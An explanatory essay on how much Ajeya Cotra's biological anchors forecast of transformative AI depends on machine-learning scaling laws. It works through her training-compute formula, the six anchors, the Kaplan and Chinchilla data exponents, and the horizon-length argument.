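# How far the biological anchors forecast rests on machine-learning scaling evidence

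## The biological anchors report and its compute formula

The biological anchors report (Cotra, 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*) forecasts when transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) could arrive. TAI is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford that much. Because the human brain is a working example of general intelligence, she bases the first estimate on the computation that a brain performs or that evolution went through to produce brains. She calls these reference quantities anchors.

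The report is a four-part draft of over 200 pages, including appendices. Cotra posted it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 with a cover note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), in which she warned that the draft might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also wrote that most of her effort so far had gone into the framework and that the numbers were "very much in flux". The draft was still widely read. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, call it the most influential of the forecasts built on computation. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, found it the most informative forecast of transformative AI, with some caveats.

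### The requirement and its affordability

Nobody can directly estimate the cost of "an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution", so Cotra narrows the question to a single trained model. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she says that if people ran many copies of this model everywhere, the world economy would grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She asks when the computation to train the model becomes affordable, not when someone will build it. The two dates could differ because a collection of specialized models and hand-written programs might transform the economy first, or because developers might have the computation but still lack the data and training environments.

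The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a machine (or a brain) works. Forecasters compare these totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^31 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^28. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training run's size spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

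That answer is a figure for 2020. Cotra estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with that year's algorithms and architectures, and treats later progress separately. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, summarized the second half of the calculation in 2022. Each year, better algorithms lower the requirement, cheaper hardware lowers the price of each FLOP, and developers become willing to spend more. Combining these trends with the 2020 requirement gives the probability that the training run is affordable by a given year. Epoch AI reports this probability as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounds her median to 2050. Biology enters the forecast almost entirely through the 2020 requirement, so finding out what kind of evidence the forecast rests on means examining that requirement.

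Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others expected human-level AI at about the time when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. That tended to put the date between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks these forecasts left out the work of finding a program for such a computer to run, which in machine learning means training. Her report is largely an attempt to estimate how much computation that training would take. That amount depends on more than the speed of a brain, so her formula also has terms that come from neural networks.

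### The formula

A neural network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it by feeding it data and nudging the parameters, over and over, so that its output improves. The cost depends on how much computation the network does for each piece of data and on how much data it needs. Cotra writes this as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Part of the formula is in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. In an example of Cotra's that Epoch AI repeats, a model runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, so it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person. Measuring FLOP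 per subjective second compares how much computation a model and a person use to process the same amount of data, regardless of their speed.

The symbols have the following meanings and origins:

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Cotra starts from an estimate of the brain's computation, about 10^15 FLOP/s, and raises it tenfold to 10^16.
- H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. Its value, which Cotra thinks could lie anywhere from one second to several years, is a matter of judgement and her largest source of uncertainty.
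- P is the number of parameters. For the neural network anchors Cotra derives it from F, using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and arrives at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.
- K and α are the constants of a scaling law, which is a fitted power law relating a model's performance, or its best size and data, to the resources that go into training. Cotra takes them from theory and experiment in machine learning.

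The data law, K × P^α, gives the number of data points that training requires. Each data point lasts H subjective seconds, so the training run takes H × K × P^α subjective seconds in total, and multiplying by F converts that time to FLOP. The exponent α determines how fast the data requirement grows with parameter count. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the data if α is 1, and less than ten times if α is below 1.

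The brain estimate behind F comes from a report by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, which she summarized for Filan. By her account, a synapse, the junction between two neurons, fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the activity inside a neuron would have to require over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing to dominate the total. Cotra acknowledged that many people find this too simple for so impressive an organ. Carlsmith looked into several places in the brain where extra computation might occur and thought most of them implausible.

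Cotra's tenfold increase on top of this combines two adjustments. She subtracts perhaps one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and adds a couple because human designs tend to fall short of evolution's (she compares cameras with eyes).

A small case shows the formula at work. Cotra estimates the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She takes an F of 10^11, a tenth of her figure for a mouse brain, and 3 × 10^9 parameters. For H she uses one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, since people need hours of play to get good at a new game. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the data law gives about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, each an hour long. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the price of computation she assumes for 2020. (Her printed line of arithmetic has 10^11 in the place of P,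 but only 3 × 10^9 produces her total.)

An error in the brain estimate affects the neural network anchors in two ways. A larger F means more computation per subjective second, and because Cotra ties P to F, it also means more parameters and therefore more training data. She estimates that changing F by one order of magnitude changes total training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

### The six anchors

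Cotra treats the anchors as rival hypotheses about which biological quantity the training run will resemble. She estimates a probability distribution for the 2020 requirement under each hypothesis and then mixes the distributions.

Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raises this "somewhat arbitrarily" by three orders of magnitude, partly because models need far more data than people do, and gets a median of 10^27 FLOP. She then assigns less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already have bought, since none of them has produced a transformative model, and the median rises to 10^28 FLOP.

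The three neural network anchors differ only in H. They all assume a model with the F described above, built like existing networks and trained on the amount of data given by the data law.

With a short horizon, feedback arrives within seconds or minutes, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. Cotra thinks short-horizon models could do a good deal of paid work, such as customer service and routine coding. The median compute estimate for the short horizon is 10^31 FLOP.

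The medium horizon runs from 15 minutes to a week or two, and its median estimate for training compute is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Cotra thinks some mix of human feedback, breaking long problems into short steps, and skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones could bring a problem with a naturally longer horizon into this range.

The long horizon has a midpoint of about one subjective year, and its median requirement is 10^38 FLOP. Cotra argues that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take a comparable amount of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

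The genome anchor keeps the same F but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a far smaller space than all possible large brains. The horizon is long, between one and 32 subjective years, but a model with so few parameters needs much less data under the data law, and the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

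Under the evolution anchor, training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, which performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP, which she uses as the median without further adjustment.

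| Anchor | Biological quantity | Uses the data law | Median FLOP, Cotra | Median FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | No | 10^28 | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | Brain FLOP/s | Yes | 10^31 | 10^32 |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, bytes in the genome, generation length | Yes | 3 × 10^33 | 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s | Yes | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
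| Long horizon | Brain FLOP/s, generation length | Yes | 10^38 | 10^37 |
| Evolution | Computation of all ancestral nervous systems | No | 10^41 | 10^41 |

Cotra's medians come from Part 3 of her report, which is more authoritative than Epoch AI's summary where the two differ. The medians are still rough. Putting the central values of F, H and P into the formula, with K and α from the video game example, gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon, which is twenty times her stated median and close to Epoch AI's median.

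Cotra makes no assumption about model size for the lifetime and evolution anchors. She calculates a biological total, adjusts it if she sees reason to, and does not need K, P or α. The other four anchors require the data law.

### Bottom-up and top-down

Comparisons of AI forecasts often rely on a distinction between bottom-up and top-down estimates. A bottom-up estimate builds the compute requirement from component quantities, which in Cotra's case are chiefly biological. A top-down estimate extrapolates the measured performance of machine-learning systems to a target level. Cotra uses neither label in Part 3, where she derives the requirement and writes of anchors and hypotheses, so "bottom-up" is best read as an interpretation of her work. Her inputs are not all biological, and she says openly that the amount of training data for the neural network anchors comes from "an empirically-derived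 scaling law".

The main top-down rival is the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the forecast depends on how much of a model's writing a judge must read to tell it from a human's.

Sarma and colleagues draw the usual contrast between Cotra's report and the Direct Approach. Their review sorts quantitative forecasts of human-level AI into expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and extrapolations of empirical trends. Cotra's report is their leading example of a compute-centric model. Forecasters using such models typically project when available computation will match some estimate of the brain's. In a note to their discussion of trend extrapolation, Sarma and colleagues classify the Direct Approach as compute-centric too, but as a model that "bypasses biological reference points". They list the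 ability to incorporate scaling laws among the strengths of compute-centric models. Because they present this as optional, a reader could easily conclude that Cotra's estimate does not depend on scaling laws.

Epoch AI says in a footnote to its summary of the report that the neural network anchors do not really correspond to any biological process. The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, whereas the neural network anchors estimate how much it would take to train a model as good as the brain, which no organism has ever done.

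The classification matters because people treat agreement between forecasts as evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, markets and compute-centric models have all moved toward earlier dates. They argue that agreement across independent methods "strengthens the signal", though they add that all the methods have significant limitations. The same reasoning would apply to Cotra's report and the Direct Approach if one relied on evidence about brains and the other on evidence about language models, since a mistake about brains would not affect the language-model estimate. But Cotra gives three quarters of her probability to the four anchors that use the data law, and the evidence for that law comes from neural networks. A single error about scaling could therefore shift both forecasts, which leaves open how large that shift would be and how much of Cotra's estimate biology determines.

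## How the report estimates training data from scaling laws

Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 3 × 10^14 parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Nobody had trained a network close to that size, so she estimated how much data it would need by extrapolating from much smaller networks with the data law, K × P^α. In Part 2, she reviews machine-learning theory and experiments on training data and arrives at central values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. The theory and experiments both concern artificial learners, so biology enters this step only through P, the number of parameters.

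### Where the exponent comes from

Theory mostly supports an exponent of 1, meaning that data should grow in proportion to parameters, for several reasons listed in Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. Bounds from statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs before its results carry over to new cases, point this way. The proportional relationship is an established result for perceptrons, which are single-layer networks. For some other simple cases, theorists have shown that error falls with an exponent of one half in both data and parameters. If that is the best possible rate in general, data and parameters should grow in proportion. The post adds that other theoretical analyses give different results, and that researchers dispute whether classical learning theory applies to deep networks at all.

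The experiments available in July 2020 disagreed on the value of α. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that error falls as a power law as the training set grows, and that the best model size grows more slowly than the training set, which means an α above 1. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an α below 1. They trained many language models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

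*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) reproduces that formula and derives a data law from it. For a model with P parameters and D data points, the formula is

loss = [(P_c / P)^(a/b) + D_c / D]^b

Here P_c and D_c are fitted constants, a is the exponent for parameters and b is the exponent for data. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the second shrinks as the data grows. Training computation is roughly proportional to P × D, because the model processes each data point once at a cost proportional to its size. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore double the data only by halving the model. To find the split with the lowest loss, the derivation trades one against the other, takes the derivative and sets it to zero. This gives

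D_c / D = (a/b) × (P_c / P)^(a/b)

so the best amount of data is proportional to P^(a/b). The exponent α in Cotra's law corresponds to the ratio a/b.

When Kaplan and colleagues fitted both exponents together, they got 0.076 for a and 0.103 for b, a ratio of 0.74. Their separate fits for parameters and data gave 0.076 and 0.095, a ratio of 0.8. Cotra's central value is so close to both ratios that these experiments probably influenced it heavily, although the match does not prove it. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted loss directly to training computation, and that result favored large models much more strongly. It implied that ten times the computation should go toward a model 5.5 times bigger, trained on only 1.8 times the data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35. *Fermi estimate* uses the formula above instead because it looks more likely to hold for very large models.

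As a check, the same page applies the derived law to GPT-3's training budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The law predicts 1.27 × 10^11 parameters, while GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11. This is weaker support for the law than it seems because, as the page points out, OpenAI used the scaling results to decide how to train GPT-3.

Kaplan and colleagues were cautious about extrapolating their fits, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list their caveats. The joint formula fitted poorly when there was little data. They had not tuned every training setting, so short training runs might have done better with other learning rates (the learning rate controls how much a network adjusts at each step). They also wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

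Cotra gives α a distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts about a sixth of the probability at 1 or higher. The pseudonymous machine-learning writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, calls this prior "pretty broad". If new experiments find α = 1, that result is therefore well within the range she already allowed for.

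### The law at brain scale

With Cotra's central values, the number of data points is

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

or about two per parameter. If each data point lasted one subjective second, the model would need some 20 million years of experience. Multiplying by F, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every subjective second of H.

Each of Cotra's medians implies a value for H, the time it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. H is about 1.5 seconds for her short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP, about 1.25 hours for the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and about half a year for the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP.

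The match is looser using the ranges of H that Epoch AI gives for the three anchors. These are 1 to 1,000, 1,000 to a million, and a million to a billion subjective seconds, each uniform on a logarithmic scale. At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, the formula gives 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Epoch AI's medians are lower by factors of about 2, 7 and 20.

Some difference is to be expected, because Cotra does not multiply central values together. Her model draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the total, repeats this many times and takes the median of the totals. In logarithms the formula is a sum:

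log F + log H + log K + α × log P

The median of a sum equals the sum of the medians if all the terms are independent and symmetric. In Cotra's model, P varies with F, and α multiplies log P, so one uncertain quantity scales another. A distribution with a longer tail on one side also shifts the result. Cotra also reduces the probability of totals low enough that companies could already have paid for them. The point product is therefore a poor substitute for the sampled forecast, though it shows well how the total responds to each input.

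The figure of 10^11 parameters in her video game example is a misprint. By the same arithmetic, it would give a total near 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times the 2 × 10^25 she reports.

### How the law amplifies the brain estimate

For the neural network anchors Cotra sets P in proportion to F. If the brain turns out to perform ten times as much computation as she thought, the model has ten times the parameters, and the data law then calls for 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much data. Each subjective second of training also costs ten times as much. The total rises by a factor of 63. In general,

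training FLOP ∝ F × F^α = F^(1+α)

so one order of magnitude in the brain estimate moves training compute by 1 + α orders of magnitude, which is 1.8 at Cotra's central value. (Her own figure of "about two" is this number rounded.)

The amplification is large because the brain estimate is so uncertain. *Fermi estimate* draws on Carlsmith's report for a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second of brain activity. That range spans four orders of magnitude, which become 7.2 in training compute if α is 0.8 and eight if α is 1. A language-model experiment that changes the estimate of α can therefore change how much neuroscientists' disagreement affects the forecast, even if it doesn't help settle that disagreement.

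Under the genome anchor, P is the number of bytes in the genome and does not depend on F, so a tenfold change in the brain estimate changes the total by exactly a factor of ten. The same is true of the lifetime anchor, which multiplies the brain's speed by a fixed number of seconds. Only the three neural network anchors magnify an error in the brain estimate, and Cotra assigns them a combined probability of 65%.

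The data term's size is based on the brain and its growth rate on neural networks, and an error in either one changes the effect of the other. The requirement therefore can't be separated cleanly into a biological part and a machine-learning part.

### Sensitivity to the exponent

The effect of a change in α depends on what is held fixed. K is the number of data points the law assigns to a model with a single parameter, which no experiment measures. If α changes and K stays at 1,700, the line pivots around that one-parameter model, which is about 14.5 orders of magnitude smaller than a transformative model. A change of 0.1 in α then changes the data requirement by about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

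The experimental evidence is strongest for models of the sizes people have trained. If the slope α turns out to be wrong, it is therefore sensible to adjust the constant K too, so that the line still gives the same data requirement at those sizes. At GPT-3's 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, Cotra's law gives 1.7 × 10^12 data points. Holding the line fixed at that point leaves only 3.2 orders of magnitude in parameter count to extrapolate, so a change of 0.1 in α changes the data requirement by about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

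The table shows the number of data points for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters under each approach.

| α | K held at 1,700 | Line held at GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 0.74 | 9 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^14 |
| 1.0 | 5 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 1.6 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^17 |

The top row shows why a fixed K is a poor choice. In that row, a brain-sized model learns from 40 million data points, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

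*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* includes a graph of exponents measured on different kinds of task, which a reader commenting on it took to range from about 0.3 to 1.6. The reader divided a median training requirement of 10^35 FLOP by 10^16 for F and 10^5 for H, which left 10^14 data points. An exponent of 0.3 would lower that number to roughly 10^7, and one of 1.6 would raise it to as much as 10^24. The reader, who said this was mental arithmetic, put the resulting uncertainty in training requirements at about 15 orders of magnitude and asked whether that was the reason to look for a better method.

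Most of that spread comes from keeping K fixed. With K held at 1,700, exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 give a range of almost 19 orders of magnitude, and with the line held at GPT-3's size they give a range of 4.2. The range of exponents is also doubtful. Epoch's researcher replied that the graph was noisy and the theory convincing enough to put more than 50% probability on an exponent of 1. The post suggests that many of the measured values are wrong, because one of the main sets of experiments, by Henighan and colleagues (2020), probably did not use the best training settings. Researchers had already found the same problem in the work on language.

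Four orders of magnitude is still a lot, and the level of the line is in doubt as well as its slope. The level at GPT-3's size comes from language modeling, where every token gives immediate feedback. A task with rarer or noisier feedback could need far more data at every model size. *Fermi estimate* tries to allow for this by keeping a/b between 0.5 and 1 but letting the constants P_c and D_c vary widely. It concludes that matching what a brain does in one second could take anywhere from 10^12 to 10^26 data points. A spread as wide as the reader's is therefore defensible, but it has to come mainly from uncertainty about the task and the size of the model, and less from the exponent. Cotra accounts for differences between tasks mostly through H.

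### Chinchilla

In March 2022, a year and a half after Cotra posted her draft, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find the best model size and amount of data for a given amount of computation. They found that when model size doubles, the data should double too, which means α in the data law is about 1.

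To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and used four times as much data, about 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tests. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above the previous best.

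The two groups' results differ partly because of the learning-rate problem in the earlier experiments. nostalgebraist explains how it could have distorted the exponent for data. Kaplan and colleagues' training settings made their models perform worse than they could have, especially in short runs. Runs on small data sets were short, so adding data seemed to help more than it really did. In the formula above, that makes b too large. Since α corresponds to a/b, this would make α too small, and Chinchilla did revise α upward.

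Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, tried to replicate that fit and found problems with the published estimates. Their corrected estimates fit the data better and agree with the other two methods, which strengthens the case for equal growth in model size and data.

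For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15 tokens. If one token counts as one data point, that is about nine times Cotra's 6.5 × 10^14, and training compute rises by the same factor. Part of the increase is already present at GPT-3's size, where Cotra's law gives nearly 10 data points per parameter and Chinchilla's ratio is roughly double that. The remaining factor of 4.4 comes from extrapolating from GPT-3's size with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.8.

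The two laws agree at about 4.4 billion parameters. Below that size, Chinchilla's gives a lower data requirement than Cotra's. The genome anchor has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, so switching to Chinchilla's ratio would reduce its data requirement by about 30%. The switch would not change the lifetime or evolution anchors, so the ninefold increase applies only to the neural network anchors.

#### Longer or shorter timelines

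Commenters under nostalgebraist's link to the Chinchilla paper disagreed about how its findings should change the forecast. Jacob Hilton thought they would push the date back a few years for anyone who puts weight on the neural network anchors. He reasoned that if transformative models will be 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will need ten times more compute than Cotra estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10.

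Daniel Kokotajlo thought that Chinchilla should, on balance, bring the forecast date forward. Chinchilla showed that developers had been using computation inefficiently and could now reach a given level of performance with less of it than earlier projections implied. He said that Cotra's framework should use a lower estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs.

nostalgebraist agreed that the discovery ought to bring transformative AI closer in reality, unless finding enough data becomes a practical problem. But it moves Cotra's forecast the other way, because her parameter count is fixed. It is the number of parameters in a model that uses about as much computation to run as a brain. The forecast waits for a model that is expensive enough to run, even if efficiency improvements keep making smaller models better in the meantime.

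Hilton and nostalgebraist are right about what the formula does. Whether it should do that depends on why one expects a transformative model to be as big as a brain. If the reason is that this kind of thinking takes a certain amount of computation per second, better training does not reduce P, and a higher data requirement only increases the computation needed for training. If the brain's size instead indicates the performance a model has to reach, discovering that smaller models can reach it should reduce P.

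Evolution's trade-offs complicate the second reading. *Fermi estimate* notes that a bigger brain burdens an animal with extra weight and energy use in every generation, while slow evolution doesn't burden it at all. This suggests the brain is small for what it does, like a network that developers have trained until it stops improving. By the page's formula, an efficiently trained model would need to be a little over twice as big to match it. But a long childhood is dangerous, and if gaining experience burdens an animal more than growing neurons does, the brain may be large for the amount of experience it gets. An artificial model could then match it with fewer parameters and more data. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and the second could be far larger than a factor of two.

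Cotra counts algorithmic progress after 2020 separately from the 2020 requirement. Someone who raises the 2020 requirement because of Chinchilla, but does not count Chinchilla as later progress, therefore leaves out the discovery's benefit. Hilton made a related point in his reply to Kokotajlo, arguing that this benefit shortens timelines only to the extent that it exceeds the progress one already expected. He did not think Chinchilla amounted to several extra years of progress.

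The dispute therefore amounts to about one order of magnitude on three of the six anchors. Because Cotra's prior already included exponents of 1 and above, nostalgebraist concluded that the news was less relevant than it had first seemed. A few months later, in the discussion of Nardo (2022), *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, the commenter Jacob Cannell raised a broader worry, writing that the main update should be less confidence in how general and useful scaling laws are. Two well-funded laboratories had studied the same kind of network on the same kind of data within about two years and had reached different exponents. Cotra's forecast depends on the law holding for a model over a thousand times larger, on tasks that may not be language tasks.

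### Newer work on data requirements

Later tests have mostly supported Chinchilla's result as a guide to allocating a training budget, which is a narrower question than the one Cotra asks. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training a model to taking a picture through a telescope, with the model's capacity as the size of the aperture and the amount of training data as the length of the exposure. A bigger aperture can make up for a shorter exposure, and vice versa, because increasing either one gathers more light and brings out finer detail. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe this tradeoff between model capacity and data.

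If data and parameters can substitute for each other, the number of parameters does not by itself determine how much data a model needs. The data law gives the combination that reaches a given loss with the least compute. Cotra's formula starts from a fixed model size, but a developer could train a model of that size for longer and get a better one, or for less time and get a worse one. The law does not establish which of these models would be transformative, because that depends on how well they perform.

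Developers now train models on far more data than the 20 tokens per parameter that minimize the training compute needed for a given performance. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The extra training makes sense for a model with many users, because a small model is cheaper to run. At the same ratio, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need almost 900 times as much data as Cotra estimated. Nobody short of computation would choose that ratio for a first transformative model, so it is no reason to raise her estimate by that much. It does show that models keep learning well past 20 tokens per parameter.

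Both laws also assume that a model sees each data point only once. A brain-sized model trained at Chinchilla's ratio would therefore need 6 × 10^15 different tokens, 20,000 times as many as GPT-3 used. A developer who ran out of new data would have to repeat some of it or generate more, and the exponents from single-pass training might not apply.

Research on where the exponents come from gives another reason for caution. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more data, using only measurements of the text. Their exponent relates loss to data, so it corresponds to b in the formula above, not to Cotra's α.

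The argument starts from how much of the preceding text a model can use to predict the next token. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(-β). In a training set of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D, and a model cannot learn from real correlations weaker than that. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). Using text from further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls toward its minimum as n^(-γ). The part of the loss that more data can remove therefore falls as D^(-γ/(2β)).

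Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained two types of language model on each collection, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. Different architectures gave consistent values of γ for the same text, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

If the exponent for data depends on the kind of data, α probably does too. An exponent from internet text might not hold for a model trained on years of simulated experience, as Cotra imagines for her long-horizon anchor. The theory does not yet give a replacement value. It covers cases where only the amount of data limits performance, does not predict the effect of model size, and was tested on two fairly small collections of text. It also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, which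 Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks.

For text, the evidence since 2020 favors replacing the exponent of 0.8 with a value near 1. With Chinchilla's ratio, this raises the point estimate from 6.5 × 10^30 to 6 × 10^31 FLOP per subjective second of H. A tenfold change in the brain estimate then changes the training estimate by 2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8. No comparable measurement at scale exists for other kinds of training. Epoch's researcher thought an exponent of 1 more likely than not but still considered the method hard to use, because the data law gives only the number of data points and H determines how long each one lasts.

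## Horizon length and the evidence for it

The effective horizon length, H, is the time it takes to tell whether a small change to a model helped or hurt. It is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Training compute is proportional to H, so a model that needs a day of experience per data point takes 86,400 times as much compute to train as a model of the same size that needs a second.

When a language model predicts the next word of a text, the prediction can be checked immediately against the actual word, so H is about one word, or a third of a subjective second. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, Epoch AI suggests that H might be the length of the sentence. Running a company is near the other extreme, because a bad hire or product choice may take months or years to affect its results. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares running a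 company with balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback arrives in under a second, and puts the difference at up to eight orders of magnitude.

H depends on how a developer trains the model as well as on the job the model will do. H would be years if the developer let a model run simulated companies for years and scored it on the profits, but seconds if the developer trained it to predict what experienced managers write and decide. Much of the disagreement about H is about whether this kind of prediction training can produce a model that does the job.

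Cotra divides the plausible values, "somewhat arbitrarily", into the short, medium and long bands of her neural network anchors.

| Band | Subjective seconds | In everyday units | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year |

(Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band. This looks like a slip, since the band has a midpoint of one year only if it starts at 10^6 seconds, as it does in Epoch AI's summary.)

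Cotra's range of horizon lengths runs from one second to 32 years. She based the lower bound on machine learning, since one second is close to the horizon of the shortest problems that developers already train models on. She based the upper bound on biology, since 32 years is longer than our ancestors needed to grow up and reproduce.

### The argument from generation time

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts with what a transformative model would have to do. To speed up economic growth tenfold, it would need to take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. A model that took over jobs would keep meeting tasks its training data did not cover and would have to learn them at work, as a new employee does. A model that did research would have to master new ideas with little help, because human researchers could not keep up with it. She concludes that in both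 cases the model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

Hand-written algorithms for training neural networks learn much less efficiently than people do. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent, applies the same simple update rule to every data point. Professional players of the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 typically train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota 2 system needed 7,000 subjective years of Dota 2. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Gradient descent has been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubts that researchers will design an algorithm by hand that learns as well as people do.

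Cotra expects them to use meta-learning instead, in which a slow, hand-written algorithm searches for a model that has its own, faster way of learning. She thinks evolution probably produced human learning by a similar search. Bees, mice, crows and octopuses can learn skills their ancestors never needed, and people train dogs over months to guide the blind or herd sheep. She infers that natural selection shaped brains for efficient learning over hundreds of millions of generations, which lasted several months or years on average.

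The last step is an analogy. If natural selection took months or years to compare two animals, a developer might need as much subjective time to compare two models. Cotra calls this a "naive" default and allows that the true value could be much lower. The argument takes the length of a trial from evolution but the number of trials from the data law, which is why the long-horizon median is a thousand times lower than the evolution anchor's.

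Cotra imagines training of this kind as a contest in which many copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds. Each episode would last several subjective years, and the developer would reward the copies that did best. A model could also spend a few subjective years writing a novel or trying to prove a theorem before a person judged the result. Such a model would have to run thousands of times faster than a human thinks, or training would take too long. OpenAI had tried a very small version of the contest, in which teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek and found strategies nobody had taught them.

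The analogy is the weakest part of the argument. The length of a generation depends on how long animals take to grow up and breed, and an animal's number of offspring depends on disease, food and luck as well as on how well it learns. A developer can test learning directly by giving two models the same unfamiliar game and comparing their scores after an hour. Cotra herself assumes a one-hour horizon in her video game example. Evolution produced efficient learners through trials that lasted months or years, but this does not show that shorter trials would fail.

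The argument is stronger for slow kinds of learning. Mastering a research field over a year may take abilities that an hour with a new game would not reveal, such as noticing after several months that an early assumption was wrong. If a transformative model needs those abilities and shorter exercises do not develop them, its developer must test for them over long periods.

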